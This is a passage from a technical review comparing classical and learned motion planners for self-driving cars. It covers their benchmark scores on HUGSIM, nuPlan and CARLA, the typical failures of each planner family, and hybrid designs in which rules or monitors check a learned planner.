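Each textbook planner combines a path source, which determines where to drive, with a trajectory method, which sets the speed and may leave the path. Look used four path sources:

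- The **reference line** itself, which ignores obstacles.
- **A\***, a standard search method that finds the cheapest route through a grid of 0.5 m cells. It blocks cells that are off the road or too close to a static obstacle.
- **Hybrid A\***, which also keeps track of the car's heading. It builds the path from short arcs that the car can drive and checks the car's full outline for collisions.
- **RRT\***, which grows a tree of random points, mostly near the reference line, and reconnects branches when it finds a better route. The branches respect a minimum turning radius.

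The four trajectory methods are:

- The **Frenet lattice**, which follows the 2010 method of Werling and colleagues, with extra candidates for stopping and following. Its cost also includes penalties for being near other road users and for leaving the road.
- **Optimisation**, which adjusts the controls of a bicycle model over 3 s, using the same cost terms as the lattice. It starts from several guesses, including copies of the path shifted left and right and a braking manoeuvre, and keeps the cheapest solution without a collision.
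- The **s–t search**, which keeps the path fixed and plans only the distance travelled over time. It blocks the combinations of distance and time that would bring the car too close to another vehicle's forecast position, then finds the cheapest speed profile through the rest.
- The **dynamic window approach**, which considers the speeds and turning rates that the car can reach within 0.5 s. It discards any arc on which the car could no longer stop before an obstacle.

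Path sources other than the reference line steer around static obstacles, except cars that might be queueing. The trajectory methods handle those cars and all moving cars.

### How HUGSIM scores a drive

*HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses Gaussian splatting to turn recorded drives into 3D scenes made of many small, semi-transparent blobs, so it can render camera images from positions the recording car never reached. An LQR controller and a bicycle model move the test car.

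Look used 436 scenarios in four tiers. The easy tier has no inserted cars, while most scenarios in the extreme tier include cars that steer at the test car. Each attacking car also plans by sampling, generating possible trajectories and choosing one that comes close to the test car's predicted position without hitting other inserted cars.

The driving score is

HD-Score = R × average of [N·D·(weighted mean of M and C)]

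R is the share of the route that the car completes. N (collisions), D (driveable area), M (time to collision) and C (comfort) have the same meaning as in the NAVSIM score. The average is over all time steps. A car that drives perfectly but covers only 10% of the route scores 10 out of 100, so a planner cannot score well by standing still. Each run starts at 1 m/s and ends at the first collision, when the car completes or leaves the route, or after about 100 s.

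### Nine of sixteen scored higher

The table shows each planner's score, with the difference from UniAD's planner (32.0) in brackets:

| Trajectory method | Reference line | A\* | Hybrid A\* | RRT\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frenet lattice | 34.9 (+2.8) | 35.9 (+3.9) | 35.1 (+3.1) | 30.7 (−1.3) |
| Optimisation | 35.6 (+3.6) | 33.8 (+1.8) | **41.8 (+9.7)** | 41.0 (+9.0) |
| s–t search | 29.5 (−2.5) | 26.2 (−5.8) | 30.7 (−1.3) | 31.2 (−0.8) |
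| Dynamic window | 31.5 (−0.5) | 35.7 (+3.7) | 33.9 (+1.9) | 28.0 (−4.0) |

The standard errors of these differences are 1.4 to 1.6 points. Six of the nine gains and two of the seven losses exceed two standard errors. The lattice's gain on the reference line, the combination closest to an ordinary Frenet planner, does not exceed two standard errors.

Luck is unlikely to explain why the best of the sixteen planners won, because two different search methods combined with optimisation each gained about 9 points.

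The standard errors are probably too small, because many scenarios are variants of the same base scene, and HUGSIM has a little over 70 base scenes. If all variants of a scene gave the same result, the standard errors would be about 2.5 times as large, or 3.5 points for the best planner. That planner's gain would still be 2.8 standard errors, but the lattice's gains would be indistinguishable from zero.

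Optimisation clearly beat the lattice only on paths from hybrid A\* and RRT\*, both of which limit how sharply the path turns. On A\* paths, the lattice scored higher. The study does not explain this pattern, but tuning may have contributed. Look tuned every planner in open loop on 120 nuScenes training scenes and copied the settings to HUGSIM unchanged. This prevented tuning on the test, but settings that match recorded driving may work poorly for some methods in closed loop. The s–t search, for example, barely accelerated from its starting speed.

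All sixteen planners collided less often per time step than UniAD's planner, but only the two best also completed more of the route.

### Which cars it avoided

The best planner, hybrid A\* with optimisation, gained most against standing and oncoming cars:

| Inserted car | Gain ± one standard error | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
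| Oncoming | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | 9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the test car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. This is consistent with the textbook planner's design, in which the path search finds a way around the standing car before the optimiser starts. For oncoming cars, the optimiser compares the planned position with the forecast at every time step, so the automated car can move aside or wait. The gain for crossing cars is large but uncertain.

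Avoiding the inserted cars does not fully explain the textbook planner's advantage, because the planner also gained 8 points when no cars were inserted. However, it left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's predicted road area often lacked the branch the car had to take.

The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's own planner against attacking cars. UniAD did not predict that these cars would turn towards the test car, so a time-based collision check could not help. In the textbook planner's worst cases, UniAD's own planner drove faster, so the test car had already passed when the attacker arrived.

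The extreme tier is also a poor test of driving. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the tier's scenarios start from implausible positions and that some attackers hit the test car whatever it does. A program that only accelerates straight ahead scored 22.7 on this tier, more than any planner in the paper's comparison that reacts to traffic.

### Was it only slower driving?

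The best textbook planner started more gently than UniAD's, reaching 2.2 m/s after 1 s, compared with 3.5 m/s. It crashed within the first 4 s in 70 runs, compared with 125 for UniAD's planner.

Look found that the textbook planner gained more where its speed was close to the learned planner's than where it was much slower. It gained 4.0 points in the 133 scenarios where it was more than 1.5 m/s slower over the first 4 s, and 14.6 points in the 110 where the speeds differed by less than 0.5 m/s. If low speed explained the gain, the gain should be largest in the scenarios where the textbook planner was much slower.

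This is good evidence that caution isn't the only cause, but the two groups may contain different kinds of scenarios. If attacking cars are more common in the first group, that alone would reduce that group's gain. Running UniAD's planned paths at the textbook planner's speed would be a cleaner test.

### Assigning blame for a crash

When an end-to-end model crashes, the cause may lie in its perception, its forecasts or its planner. Replacing only the planner can separate these causes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best textbook planner's results in the same scenarios were:

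| Textbook planner's result | Runs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the route | 31 | UniAD's perception and forecasts were good enough for a safe drive |
| Also hit a car | 131 | The cause remains unknown |
| Neither | 20 | Little, because the run ended early for another reason |

Look attributes the 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. This is reasonable, but the two planners share a perception network whose outputs can differ between runs, because the cameras record different images once the planners choose different speeds or directions. The textbook planner may have had a better view of the other car, or arrived after it had gone. To confirm the cause in a particular run, an investigator would also have to check that UniAD had detected the other car before the crash, as Ljungbergh and colleagues did for their scenarios.

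The 131 shared crashes do not show that perception was at fault, because UniAD may have missed the car or forecast its movement wrongly, both planners may have chosen badly, or the crash may have been unavoidable. Look did not rerun the textbook planner with the simulator's exact object positions, which would narrow down the cause. If the planner then avoided the crash, the original detections or forecasts would be the likely cause, but if it crashed again, better detection alone would not have helped it.

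Xiong and colleagues' learned planner scored 56.2 with exact inputs, and a camera-based model trained to copy it scored 54.8, so accurate perception added little in that system. But the camera-based model had trained partly on images rendered from the test scenes, so UniAD's perception may well cause more crashes.

The figure of 31 runs is not the net reduction in crashes either, because the textbook planner crashed in some runs where UniAD's planner did not. It also includes only crashes with cars. UniAD crashed in about two thirds of the 436 scenarios, or roughly 290, so around 110 of its crashes were presumably with buildings, fences or other fixed objects.

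### The Frenet lattice on nuScenes and nuPlan

The lattice did better on the other two benchmarks. In the open-loop test on nuScenes, its planned positions were on average 0.735 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.947 m for UniAD's planner. Part of this lead comes from the lattice starting at the car's measured speed and acceleration, which improves scores in open-loop tests. On a second distance measure, a small neural network that relies on the car's own motion was closer to the human driver than the lattice was, at 0.35 m compared with 0.43 m.

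Which planner collides less depends on the collision test. With the car's true outline, the lattice's plans collided in 0.14% of cases and UniAD's in 0.53%. With UniAD's coarser test, the rates were 0.75% for the lattice and 0.28% for UniAD. The result with the true outline is more credible, because most of the lattice's collisions in the coarser test came from two scenes with a stationary test car, whose outline that test puts in the wrong place.

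On nuPlan, the planners used the map's route as the reference line:

| Planner | Val14, replayed | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, replayed | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frenet lattice on the route | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Hybrid A\* with optimisation | 81.6 | 84.0 | 65.6 | 72.9 |

The abstract of Look's paper gives PDM-Closed's last score as 76.1, but the table gives 75.2. *DriveZero* (2026) lists 75.19, so the table is probably right, which would make the lattice's lead 4.1 points. The lattice achieved this without copying the benchmark's scoring formula, which PDM-Closed largely copies. However, Test14-hard consists of scenarios that are difficult for PDM-Closed.

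Newer learned planners do much better. DriveRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning and described in *DriveZero*, scores 89.2 on the same test, well above the 80.5 of RAD, the strongest rule-based planner in the earlier comparisons. On interPlan, the planner of Xiong and colleagues scores 70.9 with exact inputs, close to RAD's 72. Rule-based planners therefore no longer have a large lead on the harder tests.

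### How far the result extends

The best planner on HUGSIM did 8 points worse than the lattice on Val14 with replayed traffic. Look explains that searched paths cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises but HUGSIM does not. Some of the 9.7-point gain may therefore come from driving that would be illegal or dangerous on a real road. Repeating the runs with a penalty for driving in the oncoming lane would show how much of the gain does.

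HUGSIM also mostly scores the planned waypoints rather than the car's actual motion. Xiong and colleagues scored UniAD both ways and found almost no difference, but nobody has published the same check for the textbook planners.

The swap involved only one end-to-end model, first published in 2023. Newer learned models have been catching up with or overtaking the best textbook planner on the same 436 scenarios. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *WA-JEPA*, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveWLA*, describe two that also predict how the scene will develop. The last column gives each tier equal weight:

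| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| DriveWLA | 73.9 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 42.3 |
| Best textbook planner on UniAD's perception | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 41.8 |
| DrivoR | 78.0 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 35.3 |
| UniAD's planner, in Look's runs | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 | 32.0 |

The gap between DriveWLA and the textbook planner is too small to rank them, but another new model scores lower than the textbook planner. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports 30.1 for its model with each tier weighted by its number of scenarios, and the textbook planner would score 41.2 with the same weighting.

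In a different setup, the camera-based model of Xiong and colleagues scored 54.8 and UniAD scored 24.4. The model had the advantage of training on images from the test scenes and receiving the end point of the recorded drive as its goal. Still, its 30-point lead suggests that UniAD's planner poorly represents what learned planners can now do.

Replacing the planner in one of these stronger models with a textbook planner might improve results less, or even worsen them. The experiment only works with models that output readable objects, forecasts and road areas. HUGSIM also inserts only cars, so the gains don't measure how either kind of planner would respond to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

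## How do the failures of learned planners differ from those of classical ones?

Classical planners mostly fail where an engineer wrote a wrong rule, set a bad cost weight or left out a rule. Learned planners mostly fail when a scene differs from their training data, and sometimes the difference would not trouble a human driver. Both kinds ignore traffic signs unless developers build in the signs' meaning.

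Many of the experiments on learned planners come from one research group in Tübingen and use the CARLA simulator, whose repetitive scenarios encourage planners to learn shortcuts. The failure mechanisms probably apply elsewhere, but the failure rates may not.

### Small errors that build up

When a network trained to imitate human drivers makes a mistake, that mistake can lead to more, which researchers call compounding error. Suppose the network makes ten decisions per second, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the car into a situation unlike any in the recordings it was trained on. Over 100 s of driving, it would make an average of about 0.1 bad decisions if it always recovered at once, but about 48 if it never recovered, because every later decision would be bad too. For T decisions with an error probability of ε, these averages are εT and roughly εT²/2, so without recovery, doubling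 the length of the drive roughly quadruples the number of bad decisions.

A Frenet planner is less prone than a learned planner to failure in positions missing from human driving data, because its cost function favors trajectories that return to the reference line from any offset.

According to Guan and colleagues, the NoCrash benchmark made the problem explicit for networks that imitate drivers. To address the problem, ChauffeurNet, an early imitation-trained planner, added artificially disturbed trajectories to the training data so that the network also learned to recover.

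By 2023, the problem seemed to have gone away. Leading models completed most of their routes in CARLA, each about 1.5 km long, despite training only on recordings, without disturbed examples. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) explained why in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*.

### Steering towards the target point

These models received target points, which are positions in the lane centre that mark the route, on average 30 m apart. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of the end-to-end model TransFuser with target points and others with simple commands such as "turn right". A route deviation means that the car took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 m from its lane:

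| Route information | Share of route completed | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 56% | 0.86 |
| Commands, with shifted camera views in training | 54% | 0.99 |
| Target points | 84% | 0.00 |

The researchers then forced cars out of their lanes. The models with target points steered towards the nearest one, because the recorded trajectories always pass through these points. Each target point corrected the steering error that had built up since the last one, much as a reference line does for a Frenet planner. The target points thus gave the models the most important part of a detailed map, though the models had seemed to manage without one.

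The shortcut fails when the target point is far away. If the point lies around a corner, the car heads straight for it and cuts into the oncoming lane. Jaeger and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the network passes its picture of the scene to the planning part, in a way that preserves information about position. This change and the use of shifted camera views in training together cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.10 per km.

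The shortcut was still present in December 2025. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports two common failures in TF++, a successor of TransFuser. When the target point was far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned trajectory became incoherent. When the target point was in the next lane, the car steered hard towards it and ignored other traffic. Both failures happened in clear weather on open roads, so poor visibility was not the cause.

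Their fix gave the network three target points instead of one and fed them in earlier, alongside the scene. Collisions and most other infractions became rarer, but route deviations became more common because the car no longer steered sharply back to the target point after leaving the route. The shortcut had masked compounding error, and weakening the shortcut brought some of that error back. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between their model and a rule-based driver to compounding error and the model's inability to recover.

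That gap is much larger on long routes. On Bench2Drive, where routes are about 150 m long, their model scores 95 and PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver given exact object positions, scores 97. On 12 km routes in a town that the model never trained on, the model scores 4 and PDM-Lite scores 58.5. Training the model in that town as well raises its score to 14.7, so unfamiliar surroundings explain part of the difference. The long routes also contain about 100 hazards each, and PDM-Lite has no perception errors.

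### Copying speed and past actions

Suppose a recording at ten frames per second shows a car waiting 30 s at a red light. The driver sets off in only one of the 300 frames, so a network that learns "if the car is standing still, stay still" is right 99.7% of the time. In closed loop, once its car stops, it never moves again. Researchers call this the inertia problem. The similar copycat problem occurs when a network is given its recent history and learns to repeat its last action.

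*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a network whose input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. Without the dashboard in its input, it would have had to use the view of the road, so the extra information leads to worse driving.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes such failures in self-driving to feedback, in which the network's own actions change its later inputs and make them drift away from the recordings. The paper therefore proposes measuring and correcting this drift rather than searching for the true causes of the driver's actions. It accepts that the network would drive poorly even with unlimited data if a hidden cause influenced the driver but was missing from the network's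 inputs.

Neither approach has solved the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this family of failures a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Each known case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The general remedy is to ask an expert for the right action while the network is in control, which takes a lot of effort.

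Developers often avoid the inertia problem by withholding the car's speed from the planner. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) does this because adding the speed made its learned planner worse overall. The planner then appeared to infer its speed from the speed limit. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. A car already driving slowly might therefore stop braking, or even accelerate, to match the longer braking distance.

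The same paper reports another shortcut. The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle with oncoming traffic and rotated it by hand. At small angles, the planner waited. At around 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming cars were still there. PDM-Lite, which had produced the training data, starts to turn out only when the road is clear, so the road was always clear in training when the car was turned. As a result, the planner does not reassess an overtaking manoeuvre once it has begun.

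The data also contained only successful drives. In many test runs, the car kept accelerating after a crash and hit something else.

### What happens when the cues change?

PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions, so its mistakes are not perception errors. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests whether camera-based models rely on similar shortcuts, using 100 pairs of routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same road and traffic with one change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

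The success rate of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the standard routes. The next table shows the four strongest of them, together with two newer models whose results come from *AutoAgent0* (2026):

| Planner | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (exact inputs) | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
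| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| BevAD (2026) | 83.3% | 68.7% |
| AlignDrive (2026) | 75.7% | 62.7% |
| Extended PDM-Lite (rule-based, exact inputs) | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The researchers extended PDM-Lite by hand to solve these scenarios, partly to check that each one had a solution, so the last row is not evidence that rule-based planners handle surprises better.

How much a model's performance dropped depended on what the change required the car to do. For the four strongest models in the original study, a score combining driving score and success rate fell by only 7% when the car had to brake for an unfamiliar object, 34% when it had to steer around one, and 54% when it had to do something new, such as wait at a completely blocked road.

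Small changes to a scene were sometimes enough to make learned planners fail. At roadworks, PlanT 2.0 scored 100 with the usual cones and 0 when the researchers removed them but left the large warning sign. A mailbox on the centre line, where a cone might have stood, triggered a full evasive manoeuvre although it was not in the way. TF++ dropped from 33 to 0 at roadworks when the researchers removed the warning sign.

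In one test, trucks blocked the whole road. TF++ detected a vehicle but still planned to drive at full speed. In another test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, and the four models' scores fell from about 100 points to 0. TF++ scored 0 even though it has lidar, which measures distance and is not affected by a photograph.

### Traffic signs nobody taught

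Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, tested whether planners obey 34 traffic signs. They placed the signs on real street layouts and arranged the traffic so that each sign mattered. In the tests of one-way streets and banned turns, for example, the forbidden road is the shortest way to the destination. The main score is the share of runs in which the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination:

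| Planner | Type | Original planner | With hand-written sign rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rule-based | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO | Learned | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL | Learned | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Learned | 5.9% | 67.3% |

The rules control the car directly, for instance by making it brake hard before a stop line. Both families fail almost completely without the rules, and adding them improves both about equally. This is unsurprising, because the original planners had no explicit access to the rules, but it shows that a planner does not learn traffic law just by becoming good at general driving.

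Smirnova and colleagues also tried retraining. They ran all the rule-following planners, collected their best successful drives, and trained PlanT 2.0 on about 29,000 of them, with the signs as an extra input. Its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, higher than the unchanged network scored with rules added. When the researchers hid the signs' identity again in a subset of the tests, the score dropped from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the network was using the signs. The retraining still depended on hand-written rules, because planners following those rules had produced the example drives.

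In most of its remaining failures, the retrained planner obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. This happened in 24.7% of runs, while it broke the tested rule in only 3.4%. Planners also received the signs as data, so a real car would also misread some of them.

### Dangerous scenarios with a way out

A crash in a difficult test is weak evidence against a planner if no planner could have avoided it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates dangerous scenarios in which a crash can be avoided.

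The study's scenario generator starts with an ordinary traffic scene and alters the movement of one other road user, the attacker. An optimiser searches for the smallest change that endangers a car that does not react. It then keeps the attacker's movement fixed and searches for a response that avoids the collision, with the car allowed to react only once the danger is visible. Software that shares no code with the generator checks both the threat and the response. Braking in lane at no more than 2 m/s² was enough to avoid the collision in all 284 valid scenarios in the study's main set.

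The researchers ran two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, and a classical reactive planner, presumably CommonRoad's open Frenet planner of that name. A run fails if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. The brackets give 95% intervals:

| Source of scenes | Planner | Failures in starting scenarios | Failures in dangerous scenarios | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
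| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% (0–1) | 6% (2–10) | 5 (2–10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% (0–5) | 17% (11–24) | 15 (9–21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% (0–7) | 13% (8–20) | 10 (3–18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% (1–8) | 18% (8–28) | 15 (5–25) |
| CommonRoad | Classical planner | 1% (0–4) | 8% (3–14) | 7 (2–12) |

All three planners failed more often in the dangerous scenarios. Seven of the classical planner's eight failures were collisions with the attacker that simple braking would have avoided.

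The classical planner has the lowest failure rate on CommonRoad, but this does not show that it is safer. It ran in a different simulation framework, so details such as the vehicle model or collision check may have differed. The interval for its failure rate also overlaps with those of the learned planners. A fair ranking would require running all three planners in the same simulator.

Zeng and colleagues then made the scenarios with a braking lead vehicle more difficult by having that vehicle brake to a standstill. The car behind has to brake harder to avoid it, but never at more than 4 m/s² in the nuScenes scenarios. The careful drivers in UN Regulation No. 157 can brake at 6 m/s² or more.

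| Source of scenes | Planner | Failures, original braking | Failures, harder braking | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (64 scenarios) | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% | 3 (0–6) |
| nuScenes (64 scenarios) | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% | 29 (18–38) |
| CommonRoad (82 scenarios) | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% | 20 (11–29) |
| CommonRoad (82 scenarios) | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% | 43 (32–52) |

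Flow Planner hit a braking car ahead, a common hazard, in about half of the harder cases. Diffusion Planner did much better, so the two learned planners differ more from each other here than the learned and classical planners did in the previous table. The study gives no results for the classical planner in the harder scenarios.

The researchers also retrained Diffusion Planner with generated scenarios, after which it failed in 34.0% of runs on a separate set of critical scenarios. A second retraining, using example drives that kept a larger time gap and included harder braking, lowered the rate to 24.2%. It also made the car drive more slowly. In harmless versions of the same scenes, the car covered about 3 percentage points less of the human driver's distance than after the first retraining.

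Retraining the planner with the unaltered starting scenes raised its failure rate in dangerous moments to 40.5%, compared with 36.8% when it trained only on its old data. The added scenes came from the same roads but didn't include the dangerous moments.

### What went wrong on 54 routes

Crashes are only some of the failures. Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues (2026), in *TrajWAM*, published a breakdown for an end-to-end model with one of the highest scores on Bench2Drive. It completed 166 of 220 routes successfully. The other 54 ended like this:

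| Main problem | Reached the destination | Did not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Left the route | 9 | 12 |
| Ran out of time | – | 12 |
| Hit a vehicle | 8 | – |
| Drove outside its lane | 5 | – |
| Got stuck | – | 5 |
| Ran a red light | 1 | – |
| Hit a fixed object | 1 | – |
| Software crashed | – | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 30 |

Some of these 54 routes had more than one problem. Counting every problem recorded, 21 routes involved a route deviation and 13 a collision with a vehicle, so about three quarters involved no vehicle collision. Most of the hazards that Kim and colleagues found in Apollo also involved no crash.

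The counts don't identify the causes of the failures. A route deviation may result from compounding error or a misread instruction, and a timeout from excessive caution or a traffic jam. TrajWAM also drives through a PID controller, which may have caused some of the lane departures. The results come from one trained network and one pass through the routes.

### The two families compared

Each entry in the table rests on a result unless it says "argument only":

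| | Classical planners | Learned planners |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A situation outside the rules. PDM-Closed scored 0 at accident sites. | A missing or misleading cue. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 without cones. |
| Visible warning | Sometimes. Talos's planner ran out of trajectories 0.55 s before impact, but Apollo gave no sign that a lane change was impossible. | Often none. TF++ detected a vehicle blocking the road and planned full speed. |
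| Repeatability | High. FRENETIX gives the same result for the same scenario and settings. | Lower in practice. VAD scored 38.7 and 44.3 in two evaluations on the same routes. |
| Finding the cause | Often possible in the code. Kim and colleagues traced 520 hazards to 15 causes. | Possible for the trigger, by changing inputs one at a time, as with the cones. Finding the responsible weights is much harder (argument only). |
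| Means of repair | A new rule or value. Sign rules raised IDM from 7.2% to 76.9%. | New data or a changed network. Retraining raised PlanT 2.0 from 5.9% to 72.3%. |
| Risk of new failures | Low for isolated faults, since four Apollo fixes had no visible side effects. Higher where many costs interact (argument only). | Substantial. Weakening the target-point shortcut increased route deviations, and retraining on harmless scenes increased failures in critical ones. |

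The repeatability row compares a planner with a whole test, and some of VAD's variation may come from the simulator rather than the network.

Developers can design learned planners to warn of uncertainty. Jaeger and colleagues' network assigns a probability to each of four target speeds. When the car drove at the probability-weighted average, it slowed down in uncertain situations and hit 0.83 vehicles per km, compared with 1.25 per km when it drove at the most likely speed.

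The row on new failures is the least certain, because the four Apollo fixes were easy ones and say little about harder repairs.

### Which tests expose which failures?

Paired tests like those in *Fail2Drive* suit learned planners. The tester changes one detail that should have either no effect or an obvious one, and compares the results. Other useful tests start the car at an angle or off its lane centre, introduce a hazard after an overtaking manoeuvre has begun, or run for many kilometres.

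Longer routes can also reverse the ranking of two planners. HiP-AD narrowly beats SimLingo on Bench2Drive's short routes, but on routes of about 2 km it scores 7 and SimLingo scores 22. The score multiplies penalties, so it falls on longer routes even if the car makes mistakes at a constant rate. This explains why both scores drop, but not why HiP-AD's drops so much further.

A classical planner treats a pedestrian and an animal the same way if perception reports the same box and speed for both. Its weak points are the boundaries in its code, such as Apollo's limit on the distance between lanes. Testers can look for these boundaries in the code, as Kim and colleagues did, or test the planner on the tight bends and blocked lanes that cause trouble for Frenet planners.

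A test set designed around the weaknesses of one type of planner, learned or classical, makes the other type look better than it is. In a fair comparison, both teams would finish their planners before either saw the scenarios.

An average can hide large differences even on a shared test. On interPlan, PDM-Closed beats the learned planner DTPP overall but loses to it at accident sites. Two learned models can also have opposite strengths, as TrajWAM and the similar model DeepSight do on Bench2Drive:

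| Success rate | TrajWAM | DeepSight |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Overtaking | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| Emergency braking | 65.0% | 78.3% |
| Giving way | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Traffic signs | 77.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of the five | 69.9% | 70.2% |

DeepSight and TrajWAM have almost the same average skill score, but DeepSight is 13 points better at emergency braking and TrajWAM is 15 points better at merging. If emergency braking counted three times as much as each of the other skills, DeepSight's average would be about 4 points higher than TrajWAM's. TrajWAM leads by 5 points on the benchmark's main driving score.

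Driving scores are even worse at predicting whether a planner drives legally. CaRL had the highest driving score of the original planners in *TrafficSignBench* but the lowest share of runs that obeyed the sign and reached the destination. Across the nine planners without hand-written sign rules, Smirnova and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.20) between the two measures.

Reporting results separately for each type of scenario avoids this problem, provided that each type has enough runs. It also helps to run both planners on the same scenarios and count those that only one of them fails. Two planners with equal averages may fail in the same scenarios or in entirely different ones, and one could make up for the other's mistakes only if they fail in different scenarios.

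## How are classical components used to correct or back up a learned planner?

Engineers combine learned and classical components in three main ways:

- A learned policy chooses a goal, such as an offset and an acceleration, and a Frenet planner works out the trajectory.
- Hand-written rules select or adjust the trajectories that a learned planner proposes.
- A monitor lets the learned planner drive and hands control to a simpler system when it detects danger.

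Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s and a van parked 25 m ahead sticks out into its lane. The car has to move 1 m to the left to pass, but the learned component aims for only 0.5 m.

| Design | Response to the mistake | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Learned goal, Frenet trajectory | The planner draws a smooth trajectory to the 0.5 m offset | The car hits the van unless the policy corrects its goal in time |
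| Rules select or adjust | The rules reject the trajectory and pick one with a 1 m offset | The car passes |
| Monitor and simpler system | The simpler system brakes before the car is too close to stop | The car waits behind the van |

### A learned goal and a Frenet trajectory

*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy by trial and error in CARLA. Ten times a second, the policy receives an exact top-down picture of the road and traffic. It outputs an acceleration between −3.2 and 3.5 m/s² and a target offset of up to 3.5 m to either side. A Frenet planner holds the acceleration constant for 1 s and draws a quintic curve to the target offset, and a PID controller follows the resulting trajectory.

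Unlike the planner of Werling and colleagues, this one produces a single candidate and does not check it for collisions, so only the policy can avoid the van. The Frenet planner supplies smooth motion along the road, so the policy does not have to learn to steer through every bend.

Before generating the curve, the planner calculates how far the car could move sideways in 1 s at 3 m/s², which is 1.5 m if it starts with no sideways speed. If the policy outputs a 3.5 m shift, the planner targets 1.5 m instead and allows the car to still be moving sideways at the end. This reduces the peak sideways acceleration from about 20 to 4.1 m/s².

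However, the check does not enforce the 3 m/s² limit along the whole curve. A target of 1.5 m passes unchanged, but the car must end the curve with no sideways speed, so the acceleration peaks at 8.7 m/s². The car drives only the first 0.1 s of each curve before it gets a new one, but the planned acceleration reaches 6.5 m/s² within that time.

Lim and colleagues compared PlanRL with Roach, an earlier policy of the same kind that outputs steering and pedal commands directly. They also added a hand-written emergency braking rule to both. These are the averages over 76 routes:

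| | Successful routes | Route completion | Vehicle collisions per km | Times stuck per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 59% | 96% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Roach with braking rule | 68% | 95% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| PlanRL without the feasibility check | 61% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| PlanRL | 67% | 99% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| PlanRL with braking rule | 70% | 93% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

PlanRL succeeded on more routes than Roach, but its rate of vehicle collisions was the same. Its clearest gain was getting stuck less often. A braking rule alone improved Roach's success rate by about as much as the Frenet planner did. PlanRL's advantage was larger in two smaller tests in dense traffic, where its success rates were 92% and 80%, compared with Roach's 73% and 65%. It also had fewer vehicle collisions in those tests.

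Some of the gain may not come from Frenet planning. Lim and colleagues also changed the route in the input image from a filled shape to a line, and found that this improved performance. They don't report results for Roach with the same change.

### Rules that choose between two planners

At every step, Mosaic, the combination of PDM-Closed and a FlowDrive hybrid built by Le Large and colleagues, does the following:

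1. Both planners propose a trajectory.
2. A verifier forecasts the other road users at constant speed and rejects any proposal that would cause a collision within 2 s.
3. A scorer rates the remaining proposals for safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the better one.
4. If the verifier rejects both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

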